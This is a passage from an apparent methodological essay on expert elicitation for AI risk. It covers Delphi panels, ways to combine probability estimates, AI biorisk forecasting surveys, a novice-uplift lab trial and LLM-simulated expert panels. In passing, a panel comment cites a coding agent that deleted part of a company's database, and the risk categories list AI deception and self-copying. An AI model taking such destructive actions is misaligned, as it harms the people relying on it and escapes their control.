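Dalkey reports that answers usually converged strongly, with a wide spread in the first round narrowing in each later one. A few early panels split into two camps instead. Convergence is easy to mistake for learning, but it can happen without anyone exchanging a single fact. Suppose that after each round, every expert moves a fraction w of the way from their own answer x towards the panel's mean m:

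new answer = x + w(m − x)

The distances above and below the mean cancel out, so the mean stays the same while all the gaps shrink. With w at 0.3, two revisions take the specialist from 90 per cent to 82 and then 76, and her colleagues from 60 to 61 and then 62. The gap has halved, but the mean is still about 63 per cent and nobody has learned about the replica test. The mean can improve only if people further from the truth move more than people closer to it, and people can't easily tell from bare numbers which group they are in.

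In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that pressure towards consensus survives in Delphi. The pressure is partly normative, because people want to fit in, and partly informational, because they treat others' answers as evidence. Relying on others' answers can be sensible, though less so when the others all rely on the same benchmark scores. Bolger and Wright also suggest that a panellist's confidence may signal status and be a poor guide to expertise.

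Participants in three Delphi surveys gave 2,298 reasons for changing their scores. The most common, given 482 times, was that they had had time to reflect. Another 424 involved considering other people's perspectives, and 291 of those came from seeing other participants' scores. In all three surveys, more items reached consensus in the second round than in the first. Time to reflect doesn't require feedback, so an organiser could obtain that benefit by asking each expert the same question twice. A study that included a group asked twice without feedback could measure how much the feedback adds.

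Seeing the numbers might even make the panel less receptive to evidence. In Rothmund and colleagues' experiment, students who thought they were in the majority made worse use of new facts. A Delphi panellist who sees a chart of everyone's answers before reading the comments is in much the same position. A cautious organiser could therefore send out the comments first and the numbers only after the experts have responded.

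Rowe, Wright and McColl examined majority influence together with expertise and confidence in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005). On the panel of nine, the majority would draw the group towards 60 per cent, while the specialist's expertise and confidence should draw it towards 90. But an anonymous 90 could come from expertise or from overconfidence, and her colleagues can judge which only if they also see her reasons.

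### What the trials compared

In the 1970s, critics attacked Delphi, complaining that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers and that organisers presented raw opinion as systematic prediction. Helmer dismissed one critique as a "singularly vituperative attack", and a journal devoted a whole issue to the responses.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments and counted how often Delphi did better than the alternatives.

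| Delphi compared with | Studies where Delphi did better | Studies where it did worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined answers of people who did not interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If the methods were equally good and each untied study were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22 per cent of the time. The review therefore gives better evidence that Delphi beats a simple average than that it beats a meeting. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures, so the review gives an organiser little help in choosing between Delphi and the nominal group technique.

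These counts give a large, careful study the same weight as a small, careless one. According to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, few studies have tested the method's validity, and they often don't describe the relevant conditions. Those conditions could matter a great deal here. For example, a Delphi panel can learn about the replica test if its members exchange detailed reasons, but not if they exchange only medians.

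A count of wins also can't show whether Delphi won because its panellists learned facts from one another. To find out, researchers would have to distribute facts among the panellists as Stasser and Titus did, then check whether a fact given to only one panellist appeared in the comments and changed anyone else's estimate.

Bolger and colleagues argue that researchers should study when individuals change their opinions for the better, which they call "virtuous opinion change". In their method, a participant makes a forecast, receives information such as other people's opinions, and may then revise the forecast. Experimenters study each participant separately, so they do not need to assemble a real panel and can control exactly what each participant sees.

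One experiment of this kind varied the size of the group and the diversity of its opinions. People changed their forecasts more often in the smallest and largest groups than in medium-sized ones, but group size had no effect on how much their forecasts improved. A larger panel may therefore include more people with useful facts without making anyone better at using them. Bolger and colleagues list the effect of feeding back reasons, confidence or both among the questions that Delphi researchers should study. The choice of what to feed back is probably the most important design decision for a panel with one well-informed member.

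### 272 experts and 24 AI risks

The Delphi study of 24 AI risks mentioned in the first section gave participants unusually rich feedback. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran three online rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three.

Some participants may well have had evidence that others lacked. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, lists experts from the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants. Nine participants worked for companies developing the most advanced AI systems.

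Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards, and again assuming that those bodies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The experts also judged how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were, and how much responsibility each kind of actor had for addressing the risk.

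That makes 38 numbers for every risk. The experts claimed knowledge of 8.4 risks on average, so a typical participant was asked for around 320 numbers, not counting the written reasons. To reduce the burden, the researchers made the reasons optional and automatically filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds.

Both decisions are understandable, but they affect whether experts share private evidence and read each other's. A specialist who has just entered 300 numbers may not feel like describing a test that nobody has asked about. Automatically filling in each expert's previous answer helps keep a dissenter from drifting towards the group, since she has to act to change her answer, but it also lets the others easily keep their answers without reading her comment. When an answer stays the same, a reader can't tell whether the expert considered the comments and rejected them or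 just clicked through.

Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings, along with anonymous comments from other participants and summaries of those comments. The published example covers AI systems that pursue their own goals, a risk that 125 participants said they knew about. It shows an AI-generated summary above an expandable list of 12 comments. Even if a different person wrote each comment, the list represents fewer than a tenth of those participants, though the form also had a separate category for other remarks.

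The 58 people who left early also make the results harder to interpret. If experts who felt they disagreed with the panel were more likely to leave, the final answers would be closer together even if nobody had changed their mind.

### The spread behind 21.5 per cent

Assuming no new safeguards, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4), the highest estimate for any of the five risks it judged most severe. With pragmatic safeguards, the estimate fell to about 12 per cent.

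It would be a mistake to read that interval as the range of expert opinion. It describes uncertainty about the panel's mean, and a mean can be precise even when the people behind it disagree completely. The width of the interval does allow a rough estimate of the disagreement. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk answered the question, the standard deviation of their answers was about:

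(26.4 − 16.9) / (2 × 1.96) × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points

Since nobody can answer below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests many low answers and some very high ones. For example, if 90 experts answered 7 per cent and 30 answered 65 per cent, the mean would be 21.5 and the standard deviation 25, but nobody would have answered close to the published mean.

The researchers confirm that disagreement was greatest at the extremes. Most experts' overall severity scores clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to a lack of past cases, which makes risks such as dangerous capabilities harder to judge than cybercrime.

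Some of the disagreement may come from how experts read the question. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or something less tangible such as the global collapse of democracy. One expert, commenting on cyberattacks, spread the $100 billion over five years and wrote that attacks involving AI already exceeded the resulting $20 billion a year. Anyone who reasons this way should put the chance of catastrophe close to 100 per cent. A colleague who agrees about every fact but imagines a single attack that kills a million people might put it at 1 per cent.

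The histogram would show their two answers at opposite ends, and only the written comment would explain why. Another participant similarly asked whether to count all the harm done or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. Questions like these are easy to settle in the first round. If the organiser leaves them open, the panel may spend two more rounds disagreeing about what the question means rather than about AI.

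The broad categories also make individual pieces of evidence harder to place. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, weapons, persuasion, political strategy, cyberattacks and AI systems that copy themselves, among other things. The replica test would be relevant to both this category and the separate one for weapons and cyberattacks, whereas in the ransomware model it belonged to a single step in one attack.

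If the specialist raised her answer from 20 per cent to 90 because of a private test, the mean of the panel's 120 answers would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. Her evidence could noticeably affect the result only if other people read it and changed their answers too.

### Looking for one expert's evidence

Some participants clearly read one another's comments and had discussions that they could not have had if the panel had exchanged only medians. One expert quoted a line from the AI-generated summary about some colleagues' doubts that AI systems have goals of their own, and replied with the example of a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database. Another agreed with colleagues' comments about risks from many interacting AI systems and moved a rating from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable". A third acknowledged being outside the consensus but stood by a high rating.

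The summary also included one participant's forecast that by 2030, AI systems would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and would therefore be able to carry out sustained cyberattacks. The participant based this on benchmark trends and studies of how long a task AI systems can complete. The summary credited the forecast to "one" expert but left out this evidence. A reader who didn't open the full list of comments would see the forecast without the evidence needed to check it.

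Other comments contained first-hand evidence in a form that nobody could use. One participant described "a strong trend in red-team tests" towards tools that make cybercrime easier. In these tests, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. This participant may be the closest counterpart to the laboratory specialist in the published record. But the comment doesn't identify the systems or give the number of tests or their success rate. The participant was answering a general question about top concerns, so the comment isn't attached to a probability of catastrophic harm. The researchers published it under three separate risks, so a careless reader might mistake it for three reports.

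One expert pointed out that the sector labelled "Accommodation, Food, and Other Services" includes civil-society organisations, which hold data about some of the world's most vulnerable people, and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that compromised the data of more than 515,000 people. A comment about disinformation made a similar point about the sector. MIT's definition of the sector does cover civic, social and religious organisations. Yet across the 24 risks as a whole, experts almost universally agreed that the sector was among the less vulnerable.

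The panel may have been right, since hotels, restaurants and repair shops also belong to the sector. The other members may have read the comments and decided that the charities were too small a part of it to matter, or they may have looked at the first word of the label and thought of hotels. These explanations differ greatly on whether the panel used its members' knowledge, but the overall ratings fit both.

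Several comments also show that anonymity can be incomplete. One participant mentioned publishing on the topic, and another cited personal experience of deploying AI systems. The panel can learn something from such remarks about who has direct knowledge, but other participants cannot check them. They also favour people willing to advertise their credentials. An organiser who knows each participant's background could confirm such claims and add similar information for experts too modest to mention it.

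The published record makes unique evidence harder to find. The researchers selected three to five comments on each risk for representativeness, distinctness, concreteness and clarity. They considered a comment representative if it reflected a pattern across several experts. This is a reasonable way to convey the panel's general thinking, but it makes a fact that only one person knows less likely to be selected. The replica test would do well on concreteness and distinctness but poorly on representativeness. A separate list of facts that only one participant mentioned would have been short, and possibly more useful to someone assessing the risk.

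### Exposing a disagreement and explaining it

The researchers write that these are disagreements "the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves". This is largely fair for severity. They didn't try to force a consensus about the probability of catastrophe, and they published distributions of the panel's answers as well as averages. They also suggested that experts disagreed about vulnerability mainly because they lacked evidence, and about responsibility mainly because they had different values.

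They were less protective of minority views on those other two questions. The study declared consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and enough experts chose the median itself. In a group of 120, up to 12 people could be more than one point from the median without preventing a consensus. Their answers would all count the same, even if one of the 12 had seen a decisive test and the other 11 had misread the question.

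To explain a disagreement, a reader needs to connect each answer with the reasons behind it and see whether either changed. The published comments don't have participant identifiers, so readers can't match a comment to its author's estimate or to other comments by the same person. Leaving out identifiers protects anonymity, but a consistent alias for each person might have done so almost as well. None of the study's 14 supplementary files focuses on how answers changed between rounds. The comments show that some people revised their ratings and others refused to, but not how common either was or whether a particular piece of evidence changed anyone's mind.

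The researchers suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi could not. Rosenberg and colleagues' project gives only modest grounds for hope, because most of the gap between its two groups remained at the end. But that project published each participant's answers and reasons under an alias. If the Delphi study had done the same, readers could check whether the person who reported the red-team tests gave an unusually high estimate, and whether anyone else raised their estimate after reading about the tests.

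## Independent elicitation and the arithmetic of combining estimates

In independent elicitation, nobody can talk the laboratory specialist down from 90 per cent, but nobody hears about her test either.

Keeping experts apart has a statistical benefit, because their mistakes partly cancel out when their estimates are averaged. Suppose each of nine experts is typically wrong by 15 percentage points, in either direction. If their mistakes are unrelated, the mean of their estimates is typically wrong by only 15/√9, or 5 points. If their mistakes are correlated at 0.5, the mean is typically wrong by about 11 points. Discussion can create such a correlation, but so can a misleading report that all nine experts read separately.

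### Averaging the evidence and adding it up

The loss of private evidence is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on this scale. Let s be the log-odds that the shared evidence supports, and let uᵢ be the amount by which expert i's private evidence changes them. Each expert then reports s + uᵢ, and for n experts:

average of the reports = s + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n

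pooled evidence = s + (u₁ + … + uₙ)

In the example of four experts judging uplift towards a biological weapon, s is ln(1/9), or about −2.20, and each private finding adds ln 3, or about 1.10. The average of the experts' log-odds is −1.10, or 25 per cent. Pooling their evidence gives 2.20, or 90 per cent. If eight experts each had such a finding, the average would still be 25 per cent, but the pooled estimate would be 99.9 per cent.

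An organiser who knows s can recover the pooled answer without learning what any of the findings were. Adding up the reports counts the shared evidence n times, so the organiser subtracts the extra copies:

pooled log-odds = sum of the reports − (n − 1) × s

For the four experts, this is 4 × (−1.10) − 3 × (−2.20) = 2.20, or 90 per cent again. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives a more general rule with the same correction. They explain that every expert gives some weight to the common starting point, and that weight should be counted only once in the combined forecast.

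### One expert with strong evidence

Suppose instead that one expert holds all the private evidence. The shared evidence still puts the odds at 1 to 9, but she has a finding that multiplies them by 27. She estimates 75 per cent, and the other three each estimate 10. Pooling everyone's evidence also gives 75 per cent, because she already has all of it.

The mean of the four estimates is 26 per cent, and averaging their log-odds gives 20 per cent. The median is 10 per cent, and it would stay at 10 even if the lone expert were certain. Organisers often prefer the median because one careless answer can't distort it, but for the same reason a lone expert's evidence has no effect on it.

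The mean has a different weakness, which is that it can be far below the pooled answer. When four experts have moderate findings, the mean is 25 per cent and the pooled answer is 90. When one expert has a strong finding, the mean is 26 per cent and the pooled answer is 75. Both panels should trigger the developer's promised safeguards, but neither mean is above the 50 per cent threshold. Publishing the individual estimates would at least let readers tell the two panels apart.

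### Pushing an average the wrong way

Forecasting researchers have long known that averages tend to be too cautious. If several people with different information all say 60 per cent, someone who knew everything they knew could be more confident than any of them. A common remedy is extremizing, which means moving the average further towards 0 or 100 per cent. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use a standard formula for this, where p is the average and a sets the strength of the push:

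adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

They set *a* to 2.5, the value that worked best for crowds containing experts in an earlier study of more than 2,000 people who forecast international events.

This formula lowers the mean from 26 per cent to 7 on the lone dissenter's panel, and from 25 to 6 on the panel with four moderate findings. Both adjustments go in the wrong direction, because the formula pushes every estimate away from 50 per cent. A panel that moved from 10 per cent to 25 has found evidence that the risk is higher, but the formula treats any estimate below 50 as evidence that the risk is low.

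Lichtendahl and colleagues avoid this by measuring extremeness from the shared starting point. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10 per cent of days, they would call a 40 per cent forecast of rain more extreme than a 30 per cent one, although 40 is closer to 50. If the organiser multiplies the log-odds distance from the 10 per cent baseline by the same factor of 2.5, the four moderate findings give 63 per cent and the panel with the lone dissenter gives 47. Multiplying it by four, the number of experts, gives exactly 90 and 75.

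The error is especially serious for rare disasters. The push away from 50 per cent would turn a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent into about one in two million, however alarming the experts' evidence was.

### What the organiser has to know

The corrected sum works only if the private findings are independent. Lichtendahl and colleagues show how much this matters with an example about loans. Two experts start with no idea how often borrowers default, and each sees the outcomes of two loans. One sees two defaults and estimates a 75 per cent chance that the next borrower will default. The other sees one default and one repayment, and estimates 50 per cent. The average of their estimates is 62.5 per cent.

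If the two experts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is 67 per cent. If both saw one of the loans, that loan must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. Two of three loans then defaulted, and the right answer is 60 per cent. The same two estimates should therefore be adjusted upwards in the first case and downwards in the second.

Discussion creates this kind of overlap. If the four experts told each other everything and then each reported 90 per cent, 90 per cent would be the right answer, but the corrected sum would turn it into odds of almost 4.8 million to 1. Shared information helps explain why, in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing. An organiser should apply the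 correction only to estimates that people made separately before a workshop.

The baseline matters just as much, and on AI risk nobody can look it up. Suppose the four experts each report 25 per cent, as before, but the organiser is unsure what the shared evidence supports:

| Baseline the organiser assumes | Corrected answer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 25% | 25% |

*Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* reports a similar problem in laboratory experiments. When the researchers corrected a group's forecast using the actual public information, it became almost as accurate as forecasts from groups whose members had only private information. But outside such an experiment, the paper notes, "no one knows the true public information". A panel's organiser could get closer by asking each expert for two estimates, one based only on the briefing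 pack and the other on everything they know. The lone dissenter would write 10% and 75%, which would show that their private finding multiplies the odds by 27.

A formula for combining estimates also can't recover evidence that the estimates don't reflect. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes two experts who each see the result of a separate coin toss and estimate the chance that the results differ. Each must say 50 per cent, whatever they saw, but if they shared what they saw, they would know the answer. The village leaders who separately knew about the supply truck and the fire were in a similar position, since neither fact meant much without the other.

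Neyman and Roughgarden then consider a more favourable class of problems, in which each further expert's evidence adds less than the previous one's. They measure how much a method reduces the squared error of a forecast, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the evidence could achieve. For four experts, simple averaging guarantees at least 41 per cent. No other formula that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 44 per cent, but averaging the forecasts and then moving the result away from a known baseline guarantees 49 per cent. Learning the baseline can therefore improve the guarantee more than finding a better way to combine the forecasts alone.

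### Asking experts what the others will say

Experts can reveal something about their private evidence by predicting one another's answers. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy published a method in which people give their own answer and predict the share of others who will agree with it. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted.

*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* illustrates the idea with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles. Most people say yes, because most of Nevada is east of most of California, but Reno is 86 miles to the west. Suppose 30 per cent know this. They also know that most people don't, while those who are wrong have little reason to expect disagreement. If people predict on average that 15 per cent will say "west", and 30 per cent actually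 do, "west" is the surprisingly popular answer.

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out the result the method rests on, for two possible states of the world and two kinds of evidence. People's average prediction of how common a piece of evidence is always falls between its true frequencies in the two states. If the evidence turns out to be more common than predicted, the world must be in the state that makes it more common.

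Suppose each expert on a very large panel has one private test result. As in an earlier example, tests are alarming 75 per cent of the time if a model gives serious uplift and 25 per cent of the time if it doesn't, and the shared evidence implies a 10 per cent chance of serious uplift. If the model gives serious uplift, three quarters of the experts will have alarming results, yet their average estimate of the risk will be only about 20 per cent. On average, they will also predict that 35 per cent of the panel has alarming results. The actual share is far higher, at 75 per cent, so the method correctly indicates serious uplift.

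With four experts, the method can fail by chance. If two of them get alarming results, that is 50 per cent of the panel, compared with an average prediction of 32 per cent, so the method again selects serious uplift. But the two alarming results and the two reassuring ones cancel out, so the pooled probability is still 10 per cent. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) notes that the extension to more than two answers recovers the truth in the limit of a large sample, but a panel of nine is too small for that result to apply.

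Other methods use the predictions to adjust a probability instead of choosing an answer. Palley and Soll's minimal pivoting (2019) moves the average estimate away from the average prediction of others' estimates by the distance between the two. Martinie and colleagues instead weight each person's estimate in proportion to its distance from that person's prediction of everyone else's average, because someone who expects to disagree with the group presumably has information that the group lacks.

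The table applies these methods to both panels, on the assumption that no expert suspects the others have private findings and everyone therefore predicts an average of 10 per cent.

| Method | Four moderate findings (25, 25, 25, 25) | One strong finding (75, 10, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25% | 26% |
| Median | 25% | 10% |
| Mean pushed away from 50% | 6% | 7% |
| Minimal pivoting | 40% | 42.5% |
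| Martinie and colleagues' weights | 25% | 75% |
| Corrected sum of log-odds | 90% | 75% |
| Pooled evidence | 90% | 75% |

Minimal pivoting improves on the mean in both cases but still falls well short of the pooled answer. Martinie and colleagues' weights work perfectly in the case of the lone dissenter, because the three experts who expect everyone to agree with them get no weight. The weights don't help with the four moderate findings, because all four estimates are 25 and any weighted average of them is also 25.

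Martinie and colleagues tested their method on 500 true-or-false statements from school science, with 459 people recruited online. After extremizing, the method scored 6.6 points higher than the simple average on a 100-point scale and 4.2 points higher than minimal pivoting. However, about 90 people judged each statement, and exactly half the statements were true, so it was reasonable to push estimates away from 50 per cent, which it wouldn't be when forecasting an epidemic.

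The theory behind the weights also assumes that people share a starting point, receive independent evidence and know how likely others are to have each kind of evidence. AI risk experts may have little idea what their colleagues have seen. Worse, someone who is confidently wrong and knows that the others disagree gets the same weight as someone with a private test result. In SaferAI's malware pilot, one expert answered 75 per cent to the easiest puzzle, perhaps through a misunderstanding, while two others answered about 25 per cent. If all three had predicted an average of 25 per cent, the weighted group answer would have been about 75 per cent.

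### Weights from past performance

Organisers can also give more weight to experts who have been right before. The best-known procedure is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model. Before the real questions, experts answer calibration questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. For each quantity, they usually give three values: a low value they think has a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value they think has a 95 per cent chance of being too high.

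Cooke's method scores experts on calibration and information. The calibration score depends on how often the true values fall into each part of an expert's ranges. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since an expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration falls below a cut-off.

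This assumes that skill on the calibration questions carries over to the real ones. That is plausible for volcanologists judging the next eruption, but harder to defend for experts judging the first AI-assisted epidemic, because calibration questions have to be about past events. Martinie and colleagues add that collecting enough answers to suitable questions can be slow, costly or impractical.

The lone dissenter's advantage is the evidence she has seen, but the weights measure only how well people judge. If all four experts are equally good judges, she gets a quarter of the weight and the answer stays at 26 per cent. She would need more than 61 per cent of the weight to bring the panel above 50 per cent. On the panel with four moderate findings, no set of weights could help, since a weighted average cannot exceed the highest estimate.

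### Reasons with sources

The remaining option is to ask experts for their evidence. Each expert would write down the main facts behind their estimate, where each fact came from, who else is likely to know it, and what they would have estimated without it. An organiser could then tell whether four estimates of 25 per cent are based on four trials or on one trial that all four experts heard about.

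This relies less on the mathematics and more on people. Experts have to know which facts moved them, be willing and allowed to write them down, and describe them well enough for the organiser to recognise duplicates. The organiser then has to judge, rather than calculate, how strong each fact is. An organiser who doesn't understand virology could easily count two reports of the same experiment as separate evidence, or miss a flaw that another virologist would spot at once.

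But sources also let people correct the final number. If the replica test turns out to have been faulty, they can remove it and recalculate, which they couldn't do if they had only the 90 per cent figure.

### A threshold that AI had already reached

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey of biological risk shows that a panel's forecast can be out of date almost as soon as it is finished. Besides its 46 experts, the survey included 22 generalist forecasters, most of them invited for their success in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in only one. They considered 13 possible advances in AI, one at a time.

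The experts' median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison with the biosecurity group SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 could already match the virologists in April 2025.

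This was probably not a failure to share information. The Forecasting Research Institute says AI reached the threshold in the months after the survey, and the researchers ran the comparison only after seeing the forecasts. Even four ideal procedures would have missed a result that didn't exist yet. The case is still a good reason to test what can be tested before asking experts to guess it.

The survey remained useful because the experts had already answered a conditional question about such a result, so readers could move from 0.3 to about 1.5 per cent without convening another panel. The two medians also suggest how unlikely the experts had thought the early arrival of this ability was. Someone who gave both median estimates could assign it at most a 20 per cent chance, because 20 per cent of 1.5 is already 0.3.

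Another pair of answers fits together less well. The median risk was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 1.5 per cent for a good score on a written test, even though making a virus seems much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about it. The two medians may come from different experts, so perhaps nobody held both views. In a meeting, somebody might have noticed the mismatch and asked about it. The median fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

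### Seventy-seven forecasts of a laboratory trial

Most forecasts about AI catastrophes can't be checked, but in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute collected some that could be. The non-profit Active Site was still running the laboratory trial that compared novices with and without language models. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of the novices in each group would complete the three core tasks.

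| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were the most optimistic about novices, even though they know from experience how hard the work is. The trial's designers were also too optimistic. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they planned the trial's size by assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it.

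Averaging can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes in the same direction. Even if the organiser had ignored the virologists and biosecurity experts, the superforecasters' median for novices with AI would still have been three times too high. The result also doesn't prove that superforecasters are generally better at forecasts like these, because the differences between the groups were not statistically significant and all the forecasts concerned one trial.

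The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed, but AI might still have helped as much as they thought. Only 4 of 77 novices with AI succeeded, and the standard 95 per cent interval around that rate runs from about 1 to 13 per cent, well below the median forecast of 27 per cent. For the internet-only group, the interval is about 2 to 15 per cent, which includes the median forecast of 12 per cent. Together, the two medians implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial's interval for that ratio extends to 2.62.

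The trial was less sensitive than planned because so few people finished. Its researchers calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. Someone who heard only that the difference was "not significant" should therefore have lowered their odds that AI had such an effect by about a third.

The Forecasting Research Institute then used the trial much as Cooke uses calibration questions. It scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers and selected the top 15 forecasters, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their original median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole panel. Using only the top scorers' estimates would have excluded all 17 virologists, including any who had private evidence about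 a different part of the risk.

### Why the forecasts moved closer together

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. By then they had learned the trial's result and seen one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. In METR (2026), a senior member of the trial team says the result was valuable partly because it surprised most of the experts and settled a long argument about how capable novices are.

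The forecasts also converged. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates for outbreak risk ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range that was notably narrower in the second. The institute attributes this both to the trial's result and to people seeing each other's forecasts. The study's design makes it impossible to separate what people learned from the trial from any movement towards the group, which is common among Delphi panellists. The 12 people who didn't return could also have affected the spread.

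One of the new forecasts suggests that respondents relied heavily on the published figure. The median respondent expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Half of all answers lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent, a range only slightly wider than the 1.3 points that a single extra success would add in a group of 77. Individual respondents may have been much less certain than this agreement implies, because the range shows how much their central forecasts differed, not how uncertain each respondent was.

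The organiser could easily run a better design by showing everyone the trial's result, collecting new estimates, and only then revealing the other forecasts and asking again. The first change in estimates would measure the effect of the evidence, and the second would measure the effect of seeing each other's numbers. Asking for reasons at both stages would help show whether the second change involved any new facts.

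### What the laboratory notebooks added

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR therefore suggests repeating such trials about every six months. Until someone does, the most informative new evidence comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which analyzes the original participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

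One task required novices to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with language models who requested materials counted as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most lacked the practical skill. But according to the notebooks, many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, rather than 12 in 56, or 21 per cent.

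Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial could find much more uplift than the 7 per cent forecast allows for. The forecasters made that prediction months before the Rodriguez analysis appeared. Two experts could now draw opposite conclusions from the same 5.2 per cent figure if only one of them had read about the notebooks.

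Newer trials are under way, but those published so far provide little evidence about laboratory work. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial that compared how well its own model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nobody carried out the plans, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection was also in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Anyone who has seen early results from those trials would be valuable on a risk panel, but an organiser who asked only for a probability wouldn't learn the results.

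## Panels of simulated experts

SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks required thousands of estimates, but its human panel had time for only one model. For the other eight, the researchers used simulated experts, which were language models prompted to answer as security specialists. Simulated experts are cheap and fast, and an organiser can question them again whenever new evidence appears. But they may not know anything like the laboratory specialist's unpublished test result.

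### One model with five job descriptions

Murray and colleagues wrote five such descriptions, or personas, and gave each to a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the same starting figures and benchmark tasks. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) adapted these personas in *Scalable Delphi*. Their versions include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

A model that answers as a former intelligence analyst doesn't have an analyst's memories of particular cases. In the notation for hidden profiles, all copies of the model have the same shared facts S, and each private set Uᵢ is empty. The laboratory never published the replica test, so no persona can report it.

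The copies can still write different things, because a model has learned far more than it puts into one answer. The "compliance officer" might mention a rule that the "malware analyst" leaves out, and the other copies might change their estimates after reading about it. But any of them could have produced the same fact, so this is closer to reminding people of something they have forgotten than to pooling unshared information. When Murray and colleagues tried a second round of estimates, the quality did not change significantly, as one would expect if the copies had little unshared information.

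Different models may have learned somewhat different things. In the ransomware scenario, Lorenz and Fritz found that two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the personas exchanged reasons, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. Each panel used only one model, so the exchange could hardly have brought the two models together. Still, an organiser who wants variety should probably change the model before rewriting the personas.

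An organiser could also create real unshared information by giving each copy different documents. But an organiser who has all the documents could give every copy the full set, so splitting them makes sense mainly when the owners won't let anyone combine them. For example, a company might let a model read its test results only on the company's own computers.

### Delphi without people

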